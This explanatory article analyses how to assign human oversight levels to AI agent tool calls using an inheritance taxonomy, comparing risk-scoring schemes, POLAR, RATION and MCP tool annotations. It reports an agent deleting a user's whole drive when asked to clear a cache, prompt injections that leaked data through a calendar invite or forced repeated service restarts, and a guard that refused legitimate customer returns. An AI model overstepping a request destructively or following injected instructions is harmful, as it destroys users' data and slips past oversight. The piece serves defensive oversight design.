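# Deciding oversight for AI agent actions by inheriting risk attributes through a taxonomy with exceptions

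## How a taxonomy can decide the oversight of an action

A taxonomy with exceptions is a set of classes, ordered by "is a kind of", in which each class inherits the properties of the classes above it unless someone has recorded a different value lower down. For example, a penguin is a kind of bird, so it would inherit the ability to fly if nobody had recorded that penguins do not fly. Researchers in artificial intelligence began building such taxonomies in the 1970s to store everyday knowledge in computers, and spent years working out why the programs sometimes gave absurd answers. The same structure can help decide how closely a person should watch an AI agent's next action when nobody has reviewed that particular action before.

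An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. A tool is a function that the model can call to do something outside itself, such as read a file, send an email or move money, and each use of a tool is a tool call. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that carry out many steps without confirmation. For agents between these extremes, somebody has to decide which actions a person must confirm.

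If people write oversight rules one tool at a time, the rules will fall behind, because there are already many tools and AI helps to write new ones. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 tools that developers made public between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Stein estimated from downloads that tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of all use over those 16 months. AI coding assistants helped write 6% of the new tool servers (the small programs that offer tools to agents) in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026.

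Rules for single tools are also too coarse. Much of the growth that Stein measured came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a whole browser or computer. A rule about the tool "run a shell command" has to cover both listing a folder and wiping a disk. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half the active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written their own rule to let shell commands through. These rules were mostly very broad, with 5% allowing any command and another 43% allowing anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

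The alternative is to ask a person every time. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the prompts they see, but most of those commands are presumably harmless, so the figure alone is little evidence of careless review. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been more careless than an engineer working on a real database, but that alone would not explain why refusals fell as testers saw more prompts.

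A taxonomy is promising because there are far fewer kinds of action than tools. A rule about deleting data also applies to tools written later, as long as they are recognised as tools that delete data.

### From a tool call to an oversight level

An action class is a named kind of agent action, such as "delete data". More specific classes under it are its subclasses, and it is their superclass. Classes have risk attributes, which are recorded properties that bear on harm, such as whether anyone can undo the action or whether it affects people outside the organisation. The taxonomy is used to assign an action one of four oversight levels. At level 0 the action runs and is logged. At level 1 it runs and a person reviews it later. At level 2 a person must approve it first. At level 3 it does not run.

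Five classes are enough to set out the method and most of its difficulties.

| Action class | A kind of | Oversight level | Reason for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReadData | (top class) | 0 | Reading usually changes nothing |
| ReadPersonalRecords | ReadData | 2 | The records concern people who could suffer from exposure |
| DeleteData | (top class) | 2 | Deletion is often permanent |
| DeleteTemporaryFiles | DeleteData | 0 | Software can make the files again |
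| MaintenanceJob | (top class) | 0 | Routine upkeep rarely does harm |

For simplicity, the example records the oversight level directly on each class, as though it were the only risk attribute. A fuller taxonomy would record several attributes and determine the level from them.

Suppose a coding agent calls a tool named clear_build_cache, which nobody has reviewed. A build cache holds intermediate files that a compiler keeps to avoid repeating work, and the compiler can produce them again.

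1. Place the call in a class. This step is placement. The tool removes files that software can regenerate, so the call belongs in DeleteTemporaryFiles.
2. Collect the attributes of that class and of every class above it. DeleteTemporaryFiles has level 0, and its superclass DeleteData has level 2.
3. Apply overrides. An override is a value on a subclass that replaces the value the subclass would otherwise inherit. DeleteTemporaryFiles is a subclass of DeleteData, so its 0 replaces the 2.
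4. Read off the level. It is 0, and the cache is cleared with no more than a line in the log.

The third step follows the principle of specificity, which means that when information on a class conflicts with information on its superclass, the information on the more specific class takes precedence. If the agent had instead called a tool that drops a table of customer orders, placement would have stopped at DeleteData. No override would have applied, so the call would have waited for approval.

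An override can raise or lower the inherited level. ReadPersonalRecords raises it from 0 to 2, while DeleteTemporaryFiles lowers it from 2 to 0. Both work the same way logically, but lowering the level needs more care in practice because a call misclassified as DeleteTemporaryFiles runs before anyone has seen it.

The table includes MaintenanceJob because a class, or a single call, can have several superclasses, which is called multiple inheritance. For example, a nightly job that purges old customer records is both maintenance and deletion, so it inherits 0 from MaintenanceJob and 2 from DeleteData. Specificity can't resolve this conflict because neither class is a subclass of the other. Logicians call this pattern the Nixon diamond, after a standard example about Richard Nixon.

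Claude Code's auto mode already uses something close to this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that checks an agent's action against more than twenty block rules and then against a short list of exceptions. For example, one rule blocks running code from outside sources, but an exception allows installing a package that the project's manifest already lists. The block rules are defaults that the exceptions override, but they form a flat list rather than a tree of classes. Some research prototypes go further and govern agents through an ontology, a formal model of classes and the relations between them.

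### Defaults and definitions

*Research developments in multiple inheritance with exceptions* (Eklund, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of link in a network. A strict link from *p* to *q* means "*p*'s are always *q*'s", and a default link means "*p*'s are normally *q*'s but there are exceptions". "Every deletion of temporary files is a deletion of data" is a strict statement. "Deleting data needs approval" is a default, because it is true of typical deletions but may fail for some.

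Researchers disagree about what "normally" means. Some take it as a probability, so that a *p* picked at random is very likely to be a *q*. Others take it as a rule of reasoning, which is to assume that a *p* is a *q* unless you have information to the contrary. A third group, Eklund reports, leaves the meaning undefined and works only with the shape of the network. The rule of reasoning seems the better reading for oversight. An agent that compiles software all day may clear caches, which doesn't need approval, a hundred times for every other deletion. "Deletions normally need approval" is then false as a statement of frequency, but it is still sensible to assume that a call needs approval when all you know is that it deletes something.

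*I Lied About the Trees, Or, Defaults and Definitions in Knowledge Representation* (Brachman, 1985) gives the classic argument against making every property in a taxonomy a default. Systems of the time described a typical elephant and let users cancel any property that did not suit a particular one. This makes a three-legged elephant easy to represent. But if users can cancel every property, calling something an elephant guarantees nothing about it, and the class has no definition.

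The same problem arises with tools. If "removes data" is only a default of DeleteData, someone can file a tool that sends invoices under DeleteData and cancel both that default and the approval level, and no program will find a contradiction. A program also cannot infer a tool's class from its behaviour, because no behaviour is necessary or sufficient for membership.

Brachman was most concerned with composite descriptions, whose meaning depends on their parts and how those parts are combined. For example, anyone who knows the words can tell that "deletion of temporary files on a shared server" is a kind of deletion. A program can infer this only if being a deletion is part of what the expression means, and not a property that an exception could cancel.

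Other taxonomies allow no exceptions. Weida (1991), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Definitional Taxonomies*, surveys systems in which whatever holds of a class holds of everything beneath it. This restriction lets a program compute from a definition exactly where a new class belongs. If a woman is defined as a human who is female, then knowing that Liz is human and female is enough to classify her as a woman. But such a taxonomy cannot express a rule like "deletions need approval, except for temporary files".

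The four-step method needs both definitions and defaults. Placing a new call requires definitions, because nobody can sort it into classes that have no fixed membership. Collecting and overriding require defaults, because almost nothing about risk is true of a whole class without exception. So "DeleteData removes data" should be strict, "DeleteData has level 2" should be a default, and whoever maintains the taxonomy has to keep track of which statements are strict and which are defaults. This is easier for agent actions than for elephants, since software operations have fairly exact effects. It can still be hard when a class depends on what people want. For example, a file is temporary only if nobody still wants it, which can't be determined from the file's properties.

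### Trees, and classes with several parents

The method comes from two ideas about human memory. In the 1960s, Ross Quillian stored the meanings of words in a semantic network, a set of nodes joined by links, to model how people associate concepts. In 1975, Marvin Minsky proposed frames, which are sets of expectations about a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party. Weida traces the later systems to these two ideas. Two of those systems, which came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1977, already had working inheritance with overrides.

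One was FRL, the Frame Representation Language. *The FRL Manual* (Roberts and Goldstein, 1977) describes its inheritance procedure, which looks for a value on the frame in question, then on each frame above it in turn, and stops at the first frame that holds one. A specific value overrides a more general one because the search stops before reaching the general value. The other was NETL, a design for a network of many small processors that pass markers to one another in parallel. In *A System for Representing and Using Real-World Knowledge*, Fahlman (1977) built it around what he called virtual copies. If a user tells the system that Clyde is an elephant, it behaves as though it had copied the whole description of elephants for him, "with some specific alterations", without storing the copy.

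FRL's procedure works in a tree, where every class has at most one parent, because there is only one path up and the first value on it is the most specific. But real subject matter tends not to fit a tree. Eklund cites MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on infections and kept its patients, cultures, organisms and drugs in a strict tree. Its designers came to regret this because doctors often give one drug to cover several organisms.

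FRL allowed a frame to have several parents. It followed each path upwards, stopped at the first value on each, and returned the values in a single list. For the nightly purge of customer records, the list would contain both 2 and 0, and the calling program would have to interpret it.

A link that is true but redundant can cause worse problems. Suppose a careful engineer connects clear_build_cache to DeleteTemporaryFiles and also directly to DeleteData. The second link is true, because clearing a cache is a deletion. But FRL's procedure now finds 0 on one path and 2 on the other, and the exception no longer overrides anything. Preferring the shortest path doesn't help, because both classes are one link away. *A Clash of Intuitions* (Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, 1987) named FRL and NETL as examples of systems that had extended methods for trees to handle several parents and were "theoretically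 unsound" as a result. It attributed the failures to redundant links and to real ambiguity, which a simple search cannot recognise. Such a search may return whichever answer it reaches first, so an oversight system that used one could give the nightly purge level 0 or level 2 depending on the order in which somebody entered the classes.

### Too little oversight and too much

A wrong assignment gives an action either a lower level of oversight than it needs (under-oversight) or a higher one (over-oversight).

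A case of the first closely resembles the running example. In November 2025, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding environment with a built-in agent, asked it to clear a project's cache. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026), the agent reportedly ran a command that deleted the user's entire D: drive, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Based on the request, the action belongs in DeleteTemporaryFiles and gets level 0, but the command that ran belongs in DeleteData, which has level 2. Classifying the action by the request would have let the command through, even though the override was reasonable and the inheritance would have worked as designed.

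Unnecessary oversight of a single call wastes little by comparison. A reviewer who reads a prompt about a cache and clicks loses a few seconds. Under the usual trade-off, asking first is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *H* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the call is harmful, *d* is the chance that the reviewer notices, *H* is the loss if the harm occurs, and *c* is the loss from interrupting the reviewer. Because *H* can be enormous and *c* is small, this seems to favour asking almost every time.

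However, *d*, the share of dangerous commands the reviewer catches, falls as prompts accumulate. In Anthropic's study, it was 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose a bad deletion costs 10,000 dollars and an interruption costs 50 cents. Asking is then worthwhile at 17% if more than about one call in 3,400 is harmful, but at 5% only if more than one in 1,000 is. Needless prompts about caches contribute to the decline in *d*, so setting the oversight level too high on DeleteTemporaryFiles makes approvals on DeleteData less effective.

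People also stop tolerating approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had run the agent in a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In those sessions, a deletion that should wait for approval runs without it.

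## Which risk attributes a class can carry

The example taxonomy uses a single oversight level in place of several risk attributes. A class can carry a fixed value for a risk attribute only if that value is much the same for every action in the class. Other values depend on the arguments of the call (the inputs the agent passes to the tool), the state of the world when the call runs, or what the agent did earlier.

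Published lists of risk attributes vary widely. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades actions on three attributes: whether anyone can reverse them, whether they reach another party and whether they expand someone's access. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) uses six. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores twelve, but some, such as whether the agent keeps long-term memory, describe the agent rather than the action, so no action class could carry them. Five attributes cover most of what these lists include about single actions.

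| Attribute | What it records | Plausible default for DeleteData |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Whether someone can restore the earlier state | Not reversible |
| Effect on outsiders | Whether the action reaches people outside the organisation | None |
| Data sensitivity | How much harm exposure or loss of the data could do | Medium |
| Scale | How many files, people or systems one call touches | Few |
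| Cost | How much money the call spends or commits | None |

Owiredu-Ashley gave each of 24 simulated office tools, ten of which change something, one fixed value for reversibility and one for access. Effect on outsiders has no fixed value per tool because it usually depends on the recipient named in the call. When the call identifies a calendar event only by number, the effect depends on who is attending that event.

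### Where the class-level value fails

Even reversibility can differ between two calls to the same tool. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). It counts a change as exactly restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. All three conditions can vary from call to call.

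They tested this on `git_commit`, which saves a snapshot of a software project and which their own registry lists as restorable. The documented undo worked in ordinary cases, but when a merge of two lines of work was pending, it lost the markers that record the merge. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, it removed the colleague's commit from the end of the branch and left the agent's in place. The results of reopening a closed browser tab also varied. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text from a plain text box but Safari did not, and none of the three restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor.

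In planning theory, which studies how programs choose sequences of actions, Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) define reversibility relative to a set of states in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*. The strongest version requires one sequence of actions that undoes the action from every possible state, and a class marked simply "reversible" implies something close to that. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) separates this from a weaker version, in which the way to undo the action can differ from state to state. A Git commit may well be reversible in the weaker sense, since Waghmare and Sufi showed only that one way of undoing it fails in some states. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, give each action a single reversibility class and treat the reversible share of a task as known before it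 starts. The Git result is evidence against doing that for real tools.

Whether an action affects outsiders usually depends on its arguments. Owiredu-Ashley tested agents against prompt injection, an attack that plants hostile instructions in material the agent reads. One defence removed the email tool, and the benchmark then recorded no successful attacks. But in one run the agent had passed information to the attacker by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. Creating a calendar event is harmless as a class, but this one leaked information because of who was invited.

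Outsiders can also make a reversible action irreversible by acting on it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of a company that withdraws an offer but can't undo what a supplier has already done in response.

An action's class doesn't always show how sensitive its data is. The example taxonomy has a subclass for sensitive data, ReadPersonalRecords, but a general query tool reads both server logs and health records through the same function, and only the arguments show which. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds that access to sensitive data can materially raise the risk of an agent that only reads. Sensitivity can also depend on context. In a scenario from Shang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight, and the request is the same whether the computer is running a video editor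 or an intensive-care monitor.

A call's risk can also depend on earlier calls. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that, once the agent has read data, treats any call able to send data out as irreversible unless every destination is on an approved list. In a replay of 2,158 recorded runs, the guard would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, while a rule that only separates reading from writing would have paused it in 18. The guard caught the other 11 because it treated a web page request as a possible leak, although fetching a page is a read by class. It added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

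Scale varies within almost every class. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns a risk tier to each tool call together with its arguments, so a narrow read gets the lowest tier, while a broad read through the same tool can be two or three tiers higher. Agents don't reliably notice the difference themselves. Shang and colleagues tested 20 models on scenarios in which they altered one attribute at a time, and changes in scale were among the changes that produced particularly high rates of unsafe actions.

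Even the arguments of a call may not be enough to judge its cost risk. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a travel budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Each booking is within budget, but together they exceed it by 100 euros. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight.

A class can still be useful for such attributes if it stores a rule instead of a fixed value. Waghmare and Sufi give each tool the class of its broadest effect, then lower that class for particular forms of argument. They warn that a rule for lowering the class should describe a narrow form known to be safe. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT looks like a read, but it can call a function that changes data.

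The stored values are still judgements. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of the registry's ratings with AI assistance, 75 matched, 67 came out higher and six lower. Many differences came from assumptions about who might observe a change or who could repair it, which suggests that a registry should record those assumptions next to the rating.

### Why reversibility is not one scale

Trofimov and Novikov argue that a single scale from reversible to irreversible leaves out too much. They describe operations along five dimensions:

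- **Idempotence:** repeating the operation has no further effect.
- **Invertibility:** another operation undoes it.
- **Timing:** when the effect becomes visible outside, and whether the agent can delay it.
- **Determinism:** the same call produces the same effect each time.
- **Commutativity:** two operations give the same result in either order.

Commutativity and idempotence cannot both be cut-offs on a single scale from safe to dangerous, because an operation can have either property without the other. On a single scale, every operation that passed the stricter cut-off would also pass the looser one. Adding one to a counter commutes, because two additions give the same total in either order, but it is not idempotent, because doing it twice adds two. Deleting a file is idempotent, because a second deletion changes nothing, but it does not commute with writing that file.

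The counterexamples separate only two of the five dimensions, but the difference matters in practice when a call times out and the agent doesn't know whether it worked. A reversibility attribute would rate adding to the counter as safe and the deletion as dangerous. Yet retrying the deletion is harmless, while retrying the addition may count something twice, just as retrying a payment may pay an invoice twice.

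Commutativity is a further difficulty because no single class can carry it as an attribute. It is a property of pairs of operations, and it often depends on the state. For example, two withdrawals of 60 euros can happen in either order if the account holds 200 euros, but if it holds 100, the first blocks the second. A taxonomy would need a separate record of which classes interfere with each other on which resources. Tool makers rarely supply such a record, and the standard annotations for agent tools cannot fully express it.

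### POLAR: reversibility computed from classes and state

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) combines stored knowledge about tools with the current state. Before a tool call that would change something, it searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the change, scores that sequence and blocks the call if the score is too low.

The stored part is an ontology, written by hand, that links each tool to one or more of five relations. The person who writes it gives each link a weight *w* between 0 and 1 to show how confident they are in it.

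| Relation | Meaning | Score | Airline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly undoes the call | *w* | None |
| Bounded reversibility | The call is reversible while a condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the baggage on a reservation |
| Compensation | Another tool undoes the call at a known loss | *w* × (1 − loss) | Changing flights and paying the fare difference |
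| Irreversible consumption | The call uses up something nobody can replace | 0 | Using a single-use certificate |
| External side effect | The call sends something outside the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate |

Bounded reversibility depends on the state. POLAR rebuilds its record of the state at every turn from the database and the calls already made, then checks the condition against that record. The same tool with the same stored weight can therefore score 0.99 in one conversation and 0 in another.

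A sequence's score is the score of its weakest step, and POLAR requires at least 0.80. A step with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855 and passes. If another step in the sequence scores 0, the whole sequence scores 0. If scores were averaged instead, a sequence with five steps at 0.99 and one at 0 would score 0.825 and pass.

The result is a plausible way to undo the call, but it isn't guaranteed to work. The version that Kang and colleagues tested checks conditions against the state before the call and does not simulate the state after it. If the ontology omits a tool's irreversible effect, a remaining favourable link can let the call through.

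POLAR was tested on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Six models each did 150 runs per domain, with and without POLAR. Each run receives a reward between 0 and 1 for completing the task.

| Model | Airline reward without POLAR | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
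| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 | +0.111 | −0.100 | +0.038 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.291 | +0.182 | +0.029 | +0.053 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0.277 | +0.110 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 | +0.109 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527 | −0.073 | −0.242 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 | −0.119 | −0.209 | −0.060 |

Reward improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. In the airline domain, it rose for four of the six models but fell for the two strongest. In retail, it fell for five of the six, and the one gain disappeared when Kang and colleagues compared only matching runs that had finished without errors. Since all six models are well behind the leading agents of late 2026, these results give little reason to think that POLAR would help a leading agent complete more tasks.

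Task reward doesn't measure prevented harm, so it can't show whether blocking actions would make an agent safer. A block can raise the reward by stopping a mistaken booking change, or lower it by refusing a return that the customer is entitled to. Many of the retail blocks stopped returns and exchanges, which POLAR classified as external side effects. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless, so we don't know how many were harmful.

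A further doubt is that the airline gain may have come from frequent refusals and had nothing to do with the ontology. In an ablation, the researchers switched off every relation except the inverse one and ran Qwen3-8B in the airline domain. The airline ontology contains no inverse links, so this version refused nearly every change. It gained 0.087, against 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. The test can't rank the two versions because their confidence intervals overlap and each had its own baseline.

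### Turning several attributes into one level

POLAR handles one attribute. Five attributes have to be combined, and three methods are common. A maximum takes the level from the worst attribute. A weighted sum multiplies each attribute's score by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with cut-offs. A threshold rule raises the level as soon as any attribute passes its own limit.

The weighted sum can hide a severe attribute. Suppose an agent is about to delete a table of customer orders that has no backup. Reversibility scores 1.0, the worst possible, and the other four attributes score 0.1 each. With equal weights of 0.2, the total is 0.2 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.28. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025) suggest sample bands in *AURA*, a scoring framework unrelated to AURA-Eval. These bands send actions scoring 0.60 or more to a person and automatically approve those below 0.30, so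 the deletion would run without human review.

Changing the weights cannot fix this in general. An attribute needs a weight of at least 0.60 to reach 0.60 by itself, and only one attribute can have that much because the weights add up to 1. Adding attributes makes the problem worse. With twelve equally weighted attributes, the worst possible score on one contributes only 0.083.

Satta Chiris and Mishra's own example comes close to the same problem. An agent wants to submit personal details to an untrusted website, and the action scores 0.80 on consent but 0.58 overall, just short of escalation. The agent still has to confirm the email address and verify the user before it submits the form. Satta Chiris and Mishra also propose a measure of how concentrated the risk is, from 0 to 100, to catch a low total that hides one bad attribute. The deletion above would score 72, a clear warning, but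 the sample bands use only the total.

Sums can also overstate risk. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a score that adds a weight for every tool an agent has, with 0.5 for a tool that reads internal data and 5.0 for one that makes irreversible changes such as wire transfers. Ten read-only tools count as much as one that moves money, so a harmless search agent with dozens of them could land in the top risk tier. The paper replaces the sum with a bounded formula.

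Liu and colleagues avoid hidden severity by in effect taking the maximum score. They score each of their twelve attributes from 1 to 3, and a single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier. Their example decision-support system averages 1.42, below the 1.5 they associate with medium risk, but it goes in the highest tier because it scores 3 on data sensitivity. They also compute an average to separate low from medium risk, but it never changes the outcome, because the lowest tier already requires every score to be 1 and the average can't reach 1.5 unless some score is at least 2.

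They acknowledge the objection that this is too restrictive. Of the seven kinds of agent they score as illustrations, four are in the highest tier and none are in the lowest. If a taxonomy of actions produced similar results, reviewers would see so many prompts that they would stop reading them. Taking the maximum therefore works best with a few attributes that each matter on their own.

Attributes can also be strictly ranked, but this gives odd results. Owiredu-Ashley ranks any effect on another party above any irreversible effect on the user alone, so inviting a stranger to a meeting would rank above wiping the user's drive.

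Separate thresholds for each attribute seem the best fit for oversight levels. An organisation could require approval for any irreversible deletion, any payment above 200 dollars and any call that touches more than 100 files, and apply the strictest level that any of these triggers. Low values on other attributes then can't offset a severe one, and many mild values don't add up to an approval request. Someone still has to choose the limits, and a limit on a single call can't catch harm that builds up over many calls.

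### Risk that builds up over many calls

An agent might restart a service because it read an instruction to do so in a log entry. Restarting a service is routine, and a taxonomy could reasonably give it level 0. But if an attacker planted the instruction and the agent keeps following it, the restarts can keep the service offline. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari et al., 2026) uses this case to show that a run can be harmful even when a policy correctly permits every action in it. The twentieth restart belongs to the same class as the first, so no attribute of the class can distinguish them.

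RATION keeps running totals. When a user gives the agent a task, a language model extracts any limits in the request. Some apply to each action, such as at most 200 dollars per transfer, and others to the whole task, such as at most three emails. RATION also compares the run with earlier harmless runs of similar tasks. It counts all tool calls, calls that change something or contact a third party, and tokens (the units of text the model processes), and sets the threshold for each at the 95th percentile of the earlier runs. It tracks each quantity separately, so low counts on some can't offset a high count on another.

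Ordinary software then checks every call and blocks any that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool not listed for that kind of task. A call that exceeds a historical threshold only prompts the agent to reconsider, and the threshold then rises by half. This softer response makes sense because about one in twenty harmless runs will exceed a 95th-percentile threshold.

Du and colleagues tested RATION against prompt injection on four benchmarks. On DTap, the hardest, the attack success rate fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 65.7% to 69.1%. On the other three, attacks succeeded at most 1.4% of the time.

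They also added the controls one at a time, which shows how much limits on totals contribute. On the AgentDyn benchmark, attacks succeeded 53.7% of the time without a defence and 22.4% with limits on single actions. Adding limits on totals reduced this to 9.1%, adding the list of permitted tools reduced it to 5.9%, and adding the historical thresholds reduced it to 1.4%. The historical thresholds also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. Limits on totals helped much less in DTap's telecoms domain, where they cut the attack success rate from 17.2% to 14.7%. The historical thresholds made no difference there.

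Running totals can't replace attributes on classes, because RATION's historical thresholds measure activity rather than damage. Clearing forty caches might exceed them, while a command that wipes a drive adds only one call to the count. The totals are also less useful when an agent does everything through a tool that accepts free-form commands, because RATION then has few separate quantities to count. When several agents share a task, the totals have to cover all of them, since one agent can retrieve data and another can send it out without either doing anything unusual.

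## Placing a new action in the taxonomy

Risk attributes and running totals only help if the call is in the right classes. Suppose a tool called archive_orders copies last year's customer orders into a compressed file and then deletes the originals. If someone places it only in MaintenanceJob, it gets level 0 and runs without anyone seeing it. If they also place it in DeleteData, it also inherits level 2, and someone has to resolve the conflict. The level in the first case is wrong because nobody added DeleteData, but checking the inheritance logic wouldn't reveal the mistake, since inheritance works correctly in both cases.

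A system can place a new action in the taxonomy using the tool author's label, words in the tool's name, a language model's judgement, or a program that computes the class from a description of what the call does.

### The tool author's label

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool's author attach four yes-or-no annotations to it. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on using these annotations, gives the value an application should assume for any annotation the author omits.

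| Annotation | Question it answers | Assumed answer if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | If it changes something, can it do more than add to what is there? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with anything outside a closed system? | Yes |

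The defaults give an unlabelled tool the riskiest combination of attributes, so a forgotten label leads to too much oversight if the application running the agent applies the defaults. Not all applications do. False labels can lead to too little oversight, because an application may skip confirmation for a tool marked read-only, and a careless or dishonest author can put that mark on a tool that deletes files. The specification therefore calls all four annotations hints. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the developer documentation, says more bluntly that applications should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. The labels are most useful inside an organisation that runs both the agent and the servers.

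Even accurate annotations are too coarse to identify either of the two subclasses in the example taxonomy that override what they inherit. Tools that read health records and tools that read server logs are both read-only, and tools that clear a cache and tools that drop a table are both destructive. Proposals to add annotations for sensitive data were still drafts in March 2026.

The share of tools with labels depends heavily on which tools one counts. The census by Trofimov and Novikov covers 98,291 tools, from every remote server in the protocol's official registry that answered a request for its tool list in July 2026. Of these, 65.8% have a value for destructiveHint, but the annotation has no meaning on a read-only tool, and most of the tools that have it are marked read-only. It is applicable on 12.9% of all tools and marks 3.1% as destructive.

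That last figure counts only the tools whose authors labelled them destructive, so it isn't the share of tools that are destructive. It leaves out every unlabelled tool, although the protocol's defaults treat those as destructive too. The 65.8% also depends heavily on one publisher, which supplied 45% of the tools and used a template to set all four annotations on every one of them.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random in August 2026, all of which users install on their own machines through npm, a distribution service for JavaScript software. Only 195 of them started. These offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotation, compared with 41.5% for a hand-picked set of well-known servers measured with the same instrument. Popular servers are not always better labelled, however. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style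 Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, looked at 100 popular servers on GitHub and found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools.

| Sample | Tools | Tools with no annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov, remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Afsar, random local servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Shi, Fu and colleagues, popular servers | 1,856 | 82.5% |

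Afsar's random draw is the best basis for an estimate, but its 2,766 tools reflect only 194 decisions by authors, because each server's author annotated either all of its tools (72 servers) or none (122). One server had 300 tools, so a different choice by its author would have moved the result by about 11 percentage points. The estimate also covers only local npm servers that start without credentials.

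All of these figures measure coverage. Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of the tools they listed, and Afsar did not check any labels against what the tools do. A tool that wipes a disk but is labeled "read-only" would therefore count as annotated in every row of the table.

Checking a label's accuracy means comparing it with the tool's code, as Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did in *When Neither Side Confirms*, a study of who approves destructive calls. A search program picked out possibly destructive tools in 1,000 repositories from the registry, and language models read the source code of a sample. By the study's weighted figures, at least 5.4% of the destructive tools the program flagged have a read-only or non-destructive label. Including destructive tools the program missed raises this to at least 10.6%. Some of those labels may be right, because the models also counted a few reversible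 actions as destructive. Still, if one destructive tool in ten or twenty has a label that lets it skip approval, the label can't be the only basis for placement.

### Matching on names and verbs

Yao and colleagues used a search program that mostly matched tool names, and they measured how well it did. It flagged a tool if the name contained a verb such as delete, drop, send or transfer and did not begin with a reading verb such as get or list. It also flagged tools for other reasons, including a destructive annotation or a description of the action as permanent.

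Models listed every tool in 40 repositories, and 319 of the tools were destructive. The program never found 131 of these, often because the code generated its tools from a table or registered them through a wrapper. Of the 188 it found, it flagged 54 and failed to flag 134, or 71%. A matcher that used only names would have missed at least as many, since the program used names and other information.

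It also made errors in the other direction, since 97 (27%) of the 366 flagged tools that the models examined were not destructive. The sample deliberately over-represented the rarer kinds of tool, so 27% is not an estimate for flagged tools in general.

Matching on words that suggest danger can miss harmful tools and flag harmless ones. A tool called sync_folder may delete files at the destination, though no word in its name suggests deletion. A tool called send_to_back may be flagged for the word "send" when it only moves one shape behind another in a drawing. The misses matter more for oversight, because a system that treats "no match" as "harmless" will run those calls at level 0. Matching on words that suggest safety is even riskier. A rule that places anything with "cache" in its name in DeleteTemporaryFiles would correctly place clear_build_cache, but it would also include clear_session_cache,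 which might log out every customer of a shop.

### A language model's judgement

A language model can read the description, the arguments and sometimes the code, so it should classify a tool better than a list of verbs can. Stein had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort tools by whether they read, analyse or change something. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning labelled samples of 100 without seeing the model's answers, and they agreed with it 81% of the time. Agreement was lower for finer classes, and Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed with each other on fewer than 70% of tools when choosing among thousands of specific work tasks. This is a problem for a taxonomy with exceptions, because the exceptions are in the fine classes.

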